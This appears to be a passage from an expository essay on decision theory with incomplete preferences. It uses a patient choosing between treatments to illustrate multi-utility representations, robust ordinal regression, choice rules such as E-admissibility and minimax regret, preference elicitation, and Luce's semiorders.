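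The other direction has a geometrical proof, which we can draw in a plane when there are three outcomes. We represent each treatment as a point whose coordinates are its probability of partial relief and its probability of cure, so S is (1, 0) and G is (0, 0.4). A switch from one treatment to another is an arrow from the first point to the second. The switch from G to S is the arrow (1, −0.4), since the chance of partial relief rises by 1 and the chance of cure falls by 0.4.

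Call an arrow good if the patient holds the treatment at its tip to be at least as good as the one at its tail. The conditions restrict which arrows can be good:

1. By independence, it doesn't matter where an arrow starts or how long it is. Mixing both treatments half and half with a third moves the arrow and halves its length, and the patient's preference stays the same.
2. By transitivity, one good arrow followed by another makes a good arrow.
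3. By continuity, if a series of good arrows approaches some arrow, that arrow is good too.

Together these imply that the good arrows, drawn from a common starting point, fill a wedge that includes its edges. One edge of the patient's wedge is (1, −0.3), which trades a 30% chance of cure for guaranteed partial relief. The other is (−1, 0.6), which trades guaranteed partial relief for a 60% chance of cure.

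If a single utility function gives partial relief utility u, an arrow (a, c) changes expected utility by u·a + c, so the arrows that don't lower it fill a half-plane. The patient's wedge is the overlap of the half-planes for u = 0.3 and u = 0.6. The arrow from G to S changes expected utility by −0.1 when u = 0.3 and by +0.2 when u = 0.6, so neither it nor its reverse lies in the wedge, and S and G are unranked. If the patient's preferences were complete, the wedge would be a half-plane, so one utility function would be enough.

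With more outcomes, the wedge becomes a cone in a space with more dimensions. A closed convex cone is the overlap of all the half-spaces that contain it, so if a switch lies outside the cone, a flat boundary can separate the two. This boundary corresponds to a utility function that agrees with all the agent's preferences but on which the switch is a loss. So whenever the agent does not consider p at least as good as q, the set contains a function on which p has lower utility than q.

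### In what sense the set is unique

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. For this patient, the two functions with u = 0.3 and u = 0.6 are enough. The difference in expected utility between two treatments is linear in u, so a treatment with higher expected utility at both of these values also has higher expected utility at every value in between. Adding a function with u = 0.45 therefore leaves her preferences unchanged. Adding one with u = 0.7 would change them, since she would no longer prefer a 65% chance of cure to S.

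Dubra and colleagues proved that the set is unique apart from such redundancy. We can expand any set of functions by adding every function that can be made from its members by multiplying by positive numbers, adding constants, summing and taking limits. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when their expanded sets are the same. The patient's range of 0.3 to 0.6 is therefore fixed once we assign utility 0 to no relief and 1 to a cure. But the number of functions we list, and where in the range we put them, has no significance, so we can't conclude that S is better because most of the listed functions rank S higher.

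At the lower end of the range, u = 0.3, S ties with a 30% chance of cure, although the patient prefers S. The definition still ranks S above the 30% chance, because S is higher on all the other functions. But someone who maximised only the function at 0.3 might choose the 30% chance. We can avoid this by dropping both end points. McCarthy and colleagues prove that a set of functions which respects every strict preference always exists when there are finitely many outcomes.

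Evren instead characterises preferences on which p is better than q exactly when p scores higher on every function in a compact set (with finitely many outcomes, one that is bounded and includes its limits). Maximising any function in such a set gives an undominated lottery. If the set of functions and the set of available lotteries are both convex, maximising each function in turn finds all the undominated lotteries. However, a lottery that ties with another on one function and scores higher on all the others no longer counts as better, which is hard to accept as advice. Evren defends his theorem mainly as a tool for analysis.

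### Limits of the theorem

The theorem holds for any finite list of outcomes, but infinite sets cause difficulties. Dubra and colleagues' version covers some infinite sets, such as all sums of money between zero and a million pounds. It assumes a strong form of continuity, which applies when the outcomes shift gradually towards a limit as well as when their probabilities do. They left open whether a weaker form would be enough.

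McCarthy and colleagues studied one such form, which considers only mixtures of two fixed lotteries. It requires y to be at least as good as z whenever every mixture of x and y that contains some x is better than z. They showed that this is enough to guarantee a representation by a set of functions when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions, but that every larger space contains preferences that satisfy the requirement and have no such representation. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, found the same dividing line for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. The theorem holds if all the outcomes across lotteries can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and can fail if there are too many to number.

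When it fails, no collection of flat boundaries fits the cone exactly. Some switch then counts as good under every utility function compatible with the agent's preferences, even though she does not regard it as good. Acting on the rankings shared by all these functions would attribute to her a preference she doesn't have.

McCarthy and colleagues repair the result with an extra axiom called countable domination. It requires a possibly infinite list of improvements such that every improvement the agent recognises is no greater than some finite multiple of one on the list. The axiom is sufficient but not necessary, and they know of no non-trivial condition that is both. The patient's case is unaffected because it has only three outcomes.

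Dropping transitivity is also possible, but it makes the representation more complicated. According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), Hara and colleagues studied such preferences in 2019. Leonetti's version for lotteries uses a family of sets of utility functions instead of one set. Lottery p is at least as good as q if every set in the family contains a function that gives p at least as high a value as q.

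### How each answer narrows the set

Suppose the patient has so far only ranked her three outcomes, so partial relief can have any utility u between 0 and 1. She can then rank two treatments only if one first-order stochastically dominates the other. This means that, for each outcome, it gives at least as high a probability of that outcome or something better. With three outcomes, she only needs to compare the chance of cure, which is the expected utility when u = 0, and the chance of at least partial relief, which is the expected utility when u = 1.

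S is certain to give at least partial relief, while G has only a 40% chance of doing so, but G has the higher chance of cure. Neither dominates the other, so they are unranked. The same holds if G's chance of cure is changed to any other value strictly between 0 and 1. Dominance does rank some pairs of treatments. For example, a treatment with a 40% chance of cure and a 20% chance of partial relief beats G. In *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) define dominance so that it also applies when the ranking of outcomes has gaps. Under their definition, the dominant option must do at least as well as the other on every utility function that respects the ranking.

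Every comparison of gambles then adds a linear inequality. The table follows the patient's answers, with each row keeping the constraints above it.

| What she has said | Constraint on u | Range | S and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure is better than partial relief, which is better than none | 0 ≤ u ≤ 1 | 0 to 1 | Unranked |
| S is better than a 30% chance of cure | u ≥ 0.3 | 0.3 to 1 | Unranked |
| A 60% chance of cure is better than S | u ≤ 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Unranked |
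| The step from no relief to partial relief is at least as large as the step from there to cure | u ≥ 1 − u | 0.5 to 0.6 | S is better |

After three answers, S ranks above a 25% chance of cure and below a 65% chance. Answers about more complicated treatments also constrain u. If she preferred a treatment with a 20% chance of cure and a 50% chance of partial relief to a 38% chance of cure, then 0.2 + 0.5u would have to be at least 0.38, and the lower bound on u would rise to 0.36. That still wouldn't settle the choice between S and G. An answer has to raise the lower bound to at least 0.4 or reduce the upper bound to at most 0.4, and the doctor can look for questions that might do either.

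With the constraint in the last row, the doctor can settle the choice without asking the patient about gambles. But this assumes that the patient's judgements about the size of improvements match her utility under risk, which many decision theorists deny. The risk-loving patient from the first section, who felt that partial relief took her 60% of the way to a cure, would agree with the statement in the last row and still choose G, so the constraint would remove her correct utility function from the set. A doctor who isn't sure that the two match should stop at the third row.

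New answers can only remove functions from the set. If S beats another treatment on every function in the set, it will still do so after further answers, unless the patient takes something back. Averaging doesn't guarantee this. With a uniform belief, the doctor recommended S, but if the patient adds that she prefers a 45% chance of cure to S, S's average utility drops from 0.45 to 0.375 and the recommendation switches to G.

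This also helps with the objection that the ends of the range are suspiciously exact, and that we have replaced one made-up number with two. The bounds are at 0.3 and 0.6 because those are the points at which the patient gave a definite answer. She may also prefer S to a 32% chance of cure, but everything we concluded from the wider range would still be correct. (Someone who says that the range describes her preferences completely, gap and all, does have to claim that her hesitation starts at an exact point, and that is much harder to believe.)

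Sometimes no function satisfies all the constraints. If the patient said that the first step of relief was twice as large as the second, u would have to be 2/3, but her preference for a 60% chance of cure over S requires u to be less than 0.6. She may have made a mistake, or her sense of how large the steps are may differ from her utility under risk. Averaging over a range would not reveal the conflict unless someone first checked her answers against each other.

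### Between ordinal and cardinal

The table starts with purely ordinal information and moves towards a single cardinal function without reaching it. *Compromises Between Cardinality and Ordinality in Preference Theory and Social Choice* (Mandler, 2001) gives a general way to compare these intermediate positions. It describes an agent by a set of utility functions and orders assumptions about utility by how much measurement they require. If an ordinal assumption holds for a utility function, it also holds for every increasing transformation of that function, while a cardinal assumption only has to keep holding when the zero point and unit change. Several standard assumptions in economics lie between the two.

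Diminishing marginal utility is the assumption that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. The functions √x and ln(1 + x) satisfy it and x² does not, although all three rank positive sums of money in the same order, so the assumption contains more than ordinal information. It does not determine a cardinal utility function, because √x and ln(1 + x) are not linear transformations of each other and can rank gambles differently. Suppose someone can have £4 for certain or toss a coin for £20 or nothing. The toss is better under √x, with an expected utility of 2.24 against 2, but the certain £4 is better under ln(1 + x), with 1.61 against 1.52. If the certain sum is £10, every function with diminishing marginal utility ranks it at least as high as the toss.

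Mandler (2006), in *Cardinality versus Ordinality*, proposes this kind of assumption as a compromise and applies it to social policy. Utilitarians recommend some redistribution from rich to poor because they expect it to increase total utility. Mandler argues that diminishing marginal utility is enough to support their core recommendations, even though a claim about total utility seems to require exact quantities. If everyone has the same utility function, with diminishing marginal utility, then moving a pound from a richer person to a poorer one can't reduce the total, provided the poorer person doesn't end up the richer of the two. This holds for every such function, so we needn't know which one is correct.

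Mandler also showed that one supposedly ordinal theory relies on utility functions in the cardinal class. Kenneth Arrow and Tjalling Koopmans proposed the theory to explain why consumers' preferences are convex (roughly, why people like balanced bundles of goods at least as much as lopsided ones).

Jansen and colleagues provide a format for recording partial information of both types. Their preference system consists of a set of outcomes and two relations, R₁ and R₂. R₁ ranks outcomes, and R₂ ranks exchanges of one outcome for another that is at least as good. Either relation may have gaps. A function u represents the system if it meets two conditions:

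- If a is at least as good as b according to R₁, then u(a) ≥ u(b), with equality only if the agent is indifferent.
- If exchanging b for a is at least as desirable as exchanging d for c according to R₂, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), again with equality only in the case of indifference.

The system is consistent if at least one function represents it, and every function that represents it is compatible with it. If R₂ contains no comparisons between different exchanges, the information is purely ordinal. If both relations are complete and satisfy further axioms, the function is unique up to positive linear transformations. The patient's first and last answers in the table fit this format. Her ranking of outcomes goes in R₁, and her comparison of the two steps goes in R₂. Jansen and colleagues use the resulting functions to calculate expected utilities, so they must also assume that strength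 of preference matches utility under risk.

They also combine the functions with uncertain probabilities. Under their strictest rule, one option beats another only if it has the higher expected utility for every compatible function and every probability that might be correct. Suppose the doctor knows only that G's chance of cure is between 35% and 45%. If u is between 0.5 and 0.6, S still beats G, because S's lowest possible value is above G's highest.

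### Necessary and possible rankings

Decision analysts apply the same idea to options that differ on several criteria. In the previous section, the patient ranked pain relief above side effects and convenience. One formula for turning that ranking into weights favoured drug X, which is better on pain relief, and another favoured drug Y, which is better on the other two. The formulas can disagree because several sets of weights agree with her ranking. If we keep them all, pain relief can have any weight from 1/3 to 1, and X is better only when that weight is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

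Figueira, Greco and Slowinski (2007), in *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder*, present a method for such cases called GRIP, part of a family called robust ordinal regression. In an earlier method, UTA, people ranked a few options they knew well, and the method found one value function that reproduced the ranking. GRIP keeps all the functions that do. It assumes that an option's overall value is the sum of the values of its scores on each criterion, and that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the value. People need to compare only the pairs they feel sure about. They can also compare strengths of preference, for instance by saying that they prefer x to y at least as much as they prefer w to z, either overall or on one criterion.

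GRIP then produces two rankings. In the necessary ranking, x is at least as good as y if every compatible function gives x at least as high a value as y. In the possible ranking, at least one function must do so. The necessary ranking usually leaves some pairs unranked, but the possible ranking never does, because any single function ranks every pair. With only the patient's ranking of the criteria, X and Y are each possibly better than the other, but neither is necessarily better.

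Suppose the patient has tried two other drugs. The first scores 0.6 on pain relief and 0.1 on each of the other criteria, and the second scores 0.2 on pain relief and 0.7 on each of the others. If she prefers the first, pain relief must have a weight of at least 0.6, so X is necessarily better than Y. This calculation takes the scores on each criterion as fixed. GRIP also lets the value of each score vary, so it allows more functions and may need more comparisons to reach a necessary ranking. The patient can see what follows from each comparison as she adds it, and revise it if the result seems wrong.

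### Testing every function at once

There are usually infinitely many compatible functions, but a computer doesn't have to try them all. Suppose there are n outcomes with unknown utilities u₁ to uₙ. Every comparison of gambles is a linear inequality in these unknowns, and so is every comparison of exchanges. To test whether x beats y, we find the smallest possible value of x's lead,

(x₁ − y₁)u₁ + (x₂ − y₂)u₂ + … + (xₙ − yₙ)uₙ,

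among all utilities that satisfy the constraints, where xᵢ and yᵢ are the probabilities of outcome i under each option. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If the smallest lead is zero or more, x is at least as good as y on every compatible function. If it is negative, we find the largest lead as well. When the largest lead is positive and the smallest is negative, the two options are unranked.

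S's lead over G is u − 0.4. If u is between 0.3 and 0.6, the lead ranges from −0.1 to 0.2, so S and G are unranked. If u is between 0.5 and 0.6, the lead is at least 0.1, so S is better. Changing the scale changes the size of the lead but not its sign.

It makes sense to check first that at least one compatible function exists. Figueira and colleagues describe how UTA does this with another linear program, which adds an adjustable error to the value of each ranked option and minimizes the total error. Linear programs can't handle strict inequalities, so a strict preference becomes a requirement that one value exceed the other by some tiny amount. If the minimum total error is zero, a compatible function exists. If not, the analyst can allow more flexible functions, ask the person to revise her ranking, or accept a function that nearly fits it.

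The method is more useful when there are more outcomes. Suppose the hospital adds treatment T, which gives a 65% chance of major relief and otherwise no relief. The patient ranks major relief between partial relief and cure, and she prefers it to an even chance of partial relief or cure. If w is the utility of major relief, then w is at least 0.5u + 0.5 and at most 1, while u is still between 0.3 and 0.6. These constraints define a region with four corners, and any lead that is linear in u and w reaches its smallest and largest values at corners.

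| u (partial relief) | w (major relief) | T's lead over G | T's lead over S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

T scores higher than G at every corner, and therefore on every compatible function, although the patient has never compared them. Aryal's preprint *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) develops the geometry behind such results for finite sets of options, where finitely many inequalities define the compatible functions. A switch is acceptable on all of these functions exactly when it can be built up from switches the agent has already approved.

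The doctor can therefore explain the result using the patient's own answers. The patient considers major relief at least as good as an even chance of partial relief or cure, so T is at least as good as a 32.5% chance of cure together with a 32.5% chance of partial relief. She also prefers partial relief to a 30% chance of cure. Replacing the partial relief with that chance adds 9.75 percentage points, bringing the chance of cure to 42.25%. G offers only a 40% chance, so T is better. If she rejects this conclusion, she has to withdraw one of her two answers or give up independence, which allowed the replacements.

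With all three treatments available, the patient can rule out G, even though S alone did not beat it. She still has to choose between S and T, and nothing she has said so far ranks one above the other.

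## Choosing when several options survive

Keeping the patient's answers as constraints rules out some treatments but often leaves more than one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing among those that remain. To see how the rules differ, suppose the hospital offers S, G and a third treatment, H, which gives a 50% chance of partial relief, a 19% chance of cure and a 31% chance of no relief. If partial relief has utility u, H has an expected utility of 0.19 + 0.5u. The patient's answers still place u between 0.3 and 0.6.

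### Undominated options and options that could be best

Maximality permits every undominated option. The economist Amartya Sen defended it for incomplete rankings in general, and the statistician Peter Walley for agents with imprecise probabilities. H beats S when u is below 0.38 and beats G when u is above 0.42, so neither S nor G dominates H. S and G are still unranked, so the patient may take any of the three.

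E-admissibility, a rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, is stricter. It permits an option only if at least one compatible function gives that option the highest expected utility. Jansen and colleagues state both rules for sets of probabilities, but the definitions work the same way for sets of utility functions. G is best when u is below 0.4, and S is best when u is above 0.4. H is never best, because at least one of the others beats it at every value of u. It comes closest at u = 0.4, where S and G are both worth 0.40 and H is worth 0.39. So E-admissibility permits S and G but not H.

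If the patient can toss a coin between S and G, she has a reason to reject H. The toss gives her a 50% chance of partial relief, a 20% chance of cure and a 30% chance of no relief, which is H with one percentage point moved from no relief to cure. Evren allows preferences like these, in which an even mixture of two options beats a third that the agent cannot rank against either. He also describes a stricter standard of rational choice that excludes the third option. For the preferences he studies, this standard and the weaker one agree whenever the agent can choose any mixture of the available options.

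The rules disagree when she cannot randomise. A defender of maximality can point out that there is no treatment she prefers to H, so anyone who advises against H cannot say what she should take instead. A defender of E-admissibility can reply that H is a mistake whatever partial relief is worth to her. This reply is strengthened by the fact that no belief about u could lead a doctor to recommend H either. Averaging over compatible functions, on any scale, ranks these treatments as some compatible function does, and H is not best under any compatible function.

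Evren contrasts two interpretations of a set of utility functions, which match the two sides of this dispute. In the first, each function describes a way the agent might actually choose. In the second, the functions are like members of a coalition who give up an option only when they agree on a better one. H survives under the second interpretation because the members can't agree on a replacement, even though none of them would choose H.

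### Worst cases and largest regrets

Two other rules usually pick a single option. Worst-case choice compares the lowest expected utility each option has on any compatible function and picks the option with the highest. Abraham Wald proposed the idea for choices with unknown probabilities, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler extended it to sets of probabilities in 1989. S is worth at least 0.30, H at least 0.34 and G exactly 0.40, so the rule picks G.

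Minimax regret looks at how much better the agent could have done. Leonard Savage introduced it for uncertainty about the state of the world, though he offered no categorical defence of it. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, apply it to a computer system that has to recommend something to a user whose utility function it knows only in part. They define it in three steps:

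1. The regret of choosing x rather than y is the largest amount by which y's utility exceeds x's on any compatible function.
2. The maximum regret of x is its largest regret against any available option.
3. The rule recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

If the patient chooses S, her largest possible regret is 0.10, because G would have been better by that amount if u is 0.3. Her largest possible regret is 0.20 with G and 0.11 with H, in both cases because S would have been better if u is 0.6. S is therefore the minimax regret choice.

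Each rule can be described here by a single value of u. No treatment becomes worse as u rises, so each has its lowest value at u = 0.3, and a doctor who follows the worst-case rule will choose exactly like one who has settled on 0.3. Between S and G, minimax regret compares the distances from 0.4 to the bottom and top of the range, and favours S whenever the midpoint is above 0.4. With only these two treatments on offer, it therefore leads to the same choice as averaging with a uniform belief over the range, but the doctor doesn't need to hold that belief.

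With three or more options, the resemblance can break down, because minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Roughly, this principle says that adding an option nobody chooses shouldn't change the choice among the others. Suppose the hospital has only S and option J, which gives a 60% chance of partial relief, a 15% chance of cure and otherwise no relief. J is worth 0.15 + 0.6u. The largest regret is 0.03 for S and 0.09 for J, so the rule picks S. Now add G. S's largest regret rises to 0.10, because G is better by that much at u = 0.3, while J's stays at 0.09 and G's is 0.20. The rule now picks J over S, even though the added option, G, isn't chosen. With G available, J, like H, isn't best at any value of u, so minimax regret can also recommend options that E-admissibility forbids.

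### What a common scale has to mean

Like averaging over utility functions, worst-case choice and minimax regret give results that depend on which two outcomes fix the scale. Here, changing those outcomes reverses the advice. The table compares the usual scale with one that assigns 0 to no relief and 1 to partial relief. On the second scale, a cure is worth 1/u, which is between 1.67 and 3.33.

| | Lowest value (cure = 1) | Largest regret (cure = 1) | Lowest value (partial relief = 1) | Largest regret (partial relief = 1) |
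|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| G | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| H | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

On the second scale, worst-case choice picks S instead of G. S and G tie on regret at 0.33, and minimax regret picks H if it is available, although H is never best. The worst-case choice changes because every treatment now has its lowest value at u = 0.6, where a cure is worth least compared with partial relief, so the rule now chooses as if u were 0.6 instead of 0.3. Maximality and E-admissibility give the same answers on both scales.

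Like averaging, the decisive rules therefore require a reason to think that the step used as the unit matters equally to the patient on every compatible function, and her answers about gambles don't provide one.

A doctor might try to avoid the problem by translating each treatment into a chance of some concrete outcome. On any scale, S is at least as good for the patient as a 30% chance of cure, while G is a 40% chance of cure. This comparison favours G. But it is equally true that S gives partial relief for certain, while G might be no better than a 67% chance of partial relief, which favours S. The doctor still has to choose whether to compare the treatments by chances of cure or of partial relief.

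The choice is easier when there is an obvious common measure. Boutilier and colleagues mention cases where utilities are the amounts a user would pay for particular features. A maximum regret of £50 then means that some other product might be worth £50 more to the user, and the adviser can compare this with the cost of looking further. Even so, comparing one possible loss of £50 with another requires assuming that £50 matters equally in both cases.

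### Worst-case choice in practice

Operations researchers use worst-case choice when they know some facts about a utility function but not its exact shape. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, consider every utility function that meets a list of conditions. These conditions can include preferences between particular lotteries and general attitudes, such as risk aversion or an S-shaped utility function, which typically describes someone who avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses. They put such problems into a form that a computer can solve efficiently.

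One method is to choose the option with the highest worst-case certainty equivalent. An option's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is exactly as good for the agent as the option. For money, this avoids an arbitrary choice of utility scale, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change its certainty equivalents. Suppose an investor can toss a coin for £20 or nothing, and we know only that she is risk averse. She might be so cautious that the toss is worth almost nothing to her, so its worst-case certainty equivalent is £0. Then she tells us that she would take a coin toss for £10 or nothing over a sure £3. The toss for £20 is at least as good as the toss for £10, so it must be worth at least £3 to her. Her answer raises the worst-case certainty equivalent from £0 to £3, but an adviser using this method would still recommend a sure £4 over the toss.

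*Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2024) applies this approach to decisions with several experts and criteria. It extends a method that derives weights from rankings of experts, criteria and options. The new method first finds the worst-case utility function for each expert on each criterion, among all those that fit what the expert has said. These functions must also satisfy some general conditions, including that better performance never lowers utility and that additional performance matters less and less. The method then chooses the weights, allowing for errors in the rankings.

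Wang applies the method to choosing an emergency supplier during the rainstorm disaster in Zhengzhou, China. A relief agency has good reason to ask experts for rankings, which they can give quickly, and to guard against the worst case. But the method also requires normalisation, which puts every utility function on the same fixed scale. This assumption decided between S and G in the table. The application is a numerical experiment, so it can show how the ranking of suppliers responds to the assumptions, but it can't show that the agency ought to care most about the worst case.

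### Questions that reduce the possible loss

Boutilier and colleagues use minimax regret mainly to decide what to ask next. Their system begins with a lower and an upper bound on each unknown utility. It finds the option with the smallest maximum regret, and the rival option that would cause that regret. If the regret is above an acceptable level, the system asks the user a question, uses the answer to raise a lower bound or reduce an upper bound, and repeats the calculation. Each question is a standard gamble, in which the user chooses between a particular car and a chance of the best possible one.

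Ideally, the system would ask the question that would most reduce the maximum regret, averaged over a "yes" and a "no". Finding that question takes too long for large problems. A quicker method is to choose, from the utilities that affect the recommended option or its strongest rival, the one with the widest range and ask about its midpoint. On small problems, this reduced regret almost as fast as the ideal method.

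They tested the quicker method on a car rental problem with 150 unknown utilities and averaged the results across 45 simulated users. At the start, the maximum regret of the recommended car was about 18% of the utility of the best one. It was below 2% after 80 questions and almost zero within 160. In a second problem, about buying a house, maximum regret fell from 40% to below 5% in about 120 questions. These figures are upper limits on the loss, so the actual losses may have been smaller.

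A simpler method, which halves the widest range wherever it occurs, did much worse on the car problem, even though it is mathematically guaranteed to make steady progress. It wasted questions on features of cars that the company didn't offer. This supports the idea that an adviser should ask only what the decision requires, which can save many questions. In *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, Jansen, Blocher and colleagues (2021) calculate that fully describing someone's preferences over ten outcomes takes 45 questions about which outcome is better and another 4,950 about strength of preference. They propose inferring strength indirectly, either from labels the person gives each preference or from how long she takes to answer, on the assumption that quick answers indicate strong preferences.

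The 80 questions are still a lot for someone renting a car, though Boutilier and colleagues think that many is reasonable when the stakes are high. A more serious limitation is that the simulated users always had a precise utility function and answered correctly. Real users may not be able to answer at all. Boutilier and colleagues suggest that someone who is nearly indifferent may reply "I don't know", and that the system can then record the two utilities as close together. But a person may also say this because she can't compare the options, as with Jamie and the two films in the first section. Recording a near-tie would then attribute to her a preference she doesn't have, and could rule out utility functions that fit everything she has said.

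The best question to ask the patient is whether she prefers S, the recommended treatment, or G, its strongest rival, because either answer reduces the largest regret from 0.10 to zero. If the doctor instead asks whether she prefers S to a 45% chance of cure, a "yes" settles the choice in favour of S, but a "no" leaves u between 0.3 and 0.45. G then has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.05.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, consider a system that can recommend several options at once and let the user choose. They found that, under very general conditions, the best set to recommend is also the best set to ask about, whether the system uses regret or a belief about the user's utilities. Recommending the best single treatment to the patient leaves a possible loss of 0.10, but offering her S and G together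 leaves none if she can tell which is better for her. Adding H would not help because it is never the best of the three.

### Too little guidance, or preferences she never stated

A patient who asks which treatment to take may feel she has learned nothing if she hears that S and G are both permissible. Two doctors who follow E-admissibility could give different treatments to patients who gave identical answers. The permissive rules also don't measure how much is at stake. Boutilier and colleagues argue that an adviser who knows only that one option "may be preferred" to another cannot tell whether further questions are worthwhile.

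How many options the permissive rules leave depends on the treatments available. If the hospital offers S and fifty different gambles between a cure and no relief, only S and the gamble with the highest chance of cure can survive. That gamble excludes the others, just as treatment T excluded G in the previous section. Options that mix partial relief with a chance of cure are harder to exclude. If there are many of them and the range is wide, a doctor who applies maximality could be left with most of the original list.

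The decisive rules always produce some advice, but worst-case choice recommends G and minimax regret recommends S, a difference that nothing the patient said can explain. Worst-case choice also leaves out some of her answers. If the chance of cure had to be 95%, rather than 60%, to be clearly better for her than partial relief, S might be worth more than twice as much as G. The rule would still pick G, because the bottom of the range would be the same. Minimax regret uses both ends of the range, but how it weighs them depends on the scale.

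Boutilier and colleagues reply to the charge that minimax regret invents preferences by saying that regret measures the system's uncertainty about the user, which any system that gives advice will have, rather than her feelings of regret or dislike of risk. They accept that averaging is appropriate when the system has a well-founded belief about the user's utilities, but such beliefs are often harder to obtain than bounds. The maximum regret also limits the expected loss under any belief. If the doctor recommends S, the patient's expected loss can't be more than 0.10, whatever probabilities are assigned to the values in her range. Boutilier and colleagues report that procurement clients want this kind of guarantee because they don't want to "leave money on the table", even when the odds of doing so are low.

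This is a good answer if the patient has a definite indifference point that the doctor doesn't know, and if something justifies the scale. It is much weaker if she has no such point, because then there is no best treatment that S could fall short of by up to 0.10. She could still use minimax regret to compromise between the attitudes she is torn between, but that would be a further decision for her to make.

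The permissive and decisive rules can also be combined. Evren describes models in which an agent first identifies the undominated options and then chooses among them by a second criterion. The doctor could remove every treatment that the patient's answers rule out, then use regret, cost or clinical experience to choose from the rest. Removing dominated treatments first prevents the second criterion from overriding the patient's stated preferences. Worst-case choice alone, for example, ranks S no higher than a 30% chance of cure, although she has said that she prefers S.

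### Asking, waiting and staying put

The patient can also ask for more time, so a complete list of her options should include waiting. Suppose that after a month she would know her value for partial relief and could choose the better treatment. Suppose too that the delay is as bad for her as losing one percentage point of her chance of cure. Waiting is then worth 0.01 less than the better of S and G, so its expected utility is 0.39 if u is 0.4 or less, and u − 0.01 if u is higher.

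Maximality permits waiting, because waiting beats S at the bottom of the range and G at the top. Minimax regret recommends it, because its largest regret is only 0.01. Worst-case choice rejects it, because waiting could be worth as little as 0.39 and G is certain to be worth 0.40. This rule evaluates options as though u were 0.3, so it gives no weight to learning u. E-admissibility also rejects waiting, because it is not best on any compatible function. On each one, having one of the treatments now is better than having it after a month's delay.

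Waiting raises a difficulty for E-admissibility that option H didn't, because a belief about u can easily justify waiting, while none could justify H. On the uniform belief, waiting has an expected utility of about 0.457, compared with 0.45 for S. If we apply E-admissibility one function at a time, we treat the patient as though she already knew which function was hers and had nothing to learn. A defender of the rule could restrict it to the choice of treatment, but would then need a different rule for deciding whether to gather more information.

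The rules that allow waiting also differ in how much utility the doctor should give up for it. A doctor who follows minimax regret would accept any delay that lowers utility by less than 0.10, the largest regret of S. A doctor who averages with a uniform belief would accept a loss of at most about 0.017, because in two thirds of cases the patient would only learn that S had been right. Minimax regret can therefore lead to a great deal of questioning, and the doctor needs some other reason to stop. Boutilier and colleagues suggest stopping when the burden of further questions outweighs the improvement they could bring. If the patient would be no closer to an answer after a month, waiting only takes up her time, and taking the better-looking treatment now would be no worse.

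Another possible rule is that the agent leaves the status quo only for an option she ranks above it in her answers. Under this rule, the patient should stay on whichever of S and G she already takes. The rule requires no common scale and no number for partial relief. A later section considers whether it also protects her against sure losses over time.

But the advice depends on where she starts. Two patients with the same preferences may end up on different treatments because their previous doctors made different choices. For a new patient, the status quo is no relief. Both S and G beat it, so she should accept treatment, but the rule doesn't determine which one. One of Armbruster and Delage's methods can help her choose. It uses stochastic dominance constraints, which typically require the chosen option to be at least as good as some benchmark on every compatible function. The decision maker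 can then pursue a separate goal, such as low cost, among the options that pass. With no relief as the benchmark, S and G both pass, and the patient could take the cheaper one.

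## Differences too small to notice

The patient can also use a single number for partial relief but ignore small differences, such as S's 0.05 advantage over G at the midpoint of her range.

This view comes from nineteenth-century psychologists, who found that people often fail to notice small changes in weight or brightness. The smallest change that a person reliably detects is the just noticeable difference, or threshold. A few economists applied the idea to preferences in the 1930s, and *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) gave the theory its standard form.

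### The 401 cups of coffee

Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's best-known example, in which someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is given 401 cups. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five cubes. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference were transitive, he would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 2, then cup 0 and cup 3, and eventually cup 0 and cup 400. But he prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

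Luce's solution is to keep the utility function and give up the transitivity of indifference. The drinker prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ,

where δ is a fixed positive threshold. Suppose each extra hundredth of a cube lowers his utility by 1, and his threshold is 50.

| Cups | Difference in utility | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | None |
| 0 and 50 | 50 | None |
| 50 and 100 | 50 | None |
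| 0 and 100 | 100 | Cup 0 |
| 0 and 400 | 400 | Cup 0 |

He is indifferent between cups 0 and 50 and between cups 50 and 100, but not between cups 0 and 100, because the two differences add up to more than his threshold, δ. Strict preference is still transitive. If the utility of x exceeds that of y by more than δ, and the utility of y exceeds that of z by more than δ, then the utility of x exceeds that of z by more than 2δ.

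Preferences of this kind form a semiorder, which satisfies three conditions:

- No option is preferred to itself.
- If w is preferred to x, and y to z, then w is preferred to z or y is preferred to x.
- If w is preferred to x, and x to y, then any fourth option z is either worse than w or better than y.

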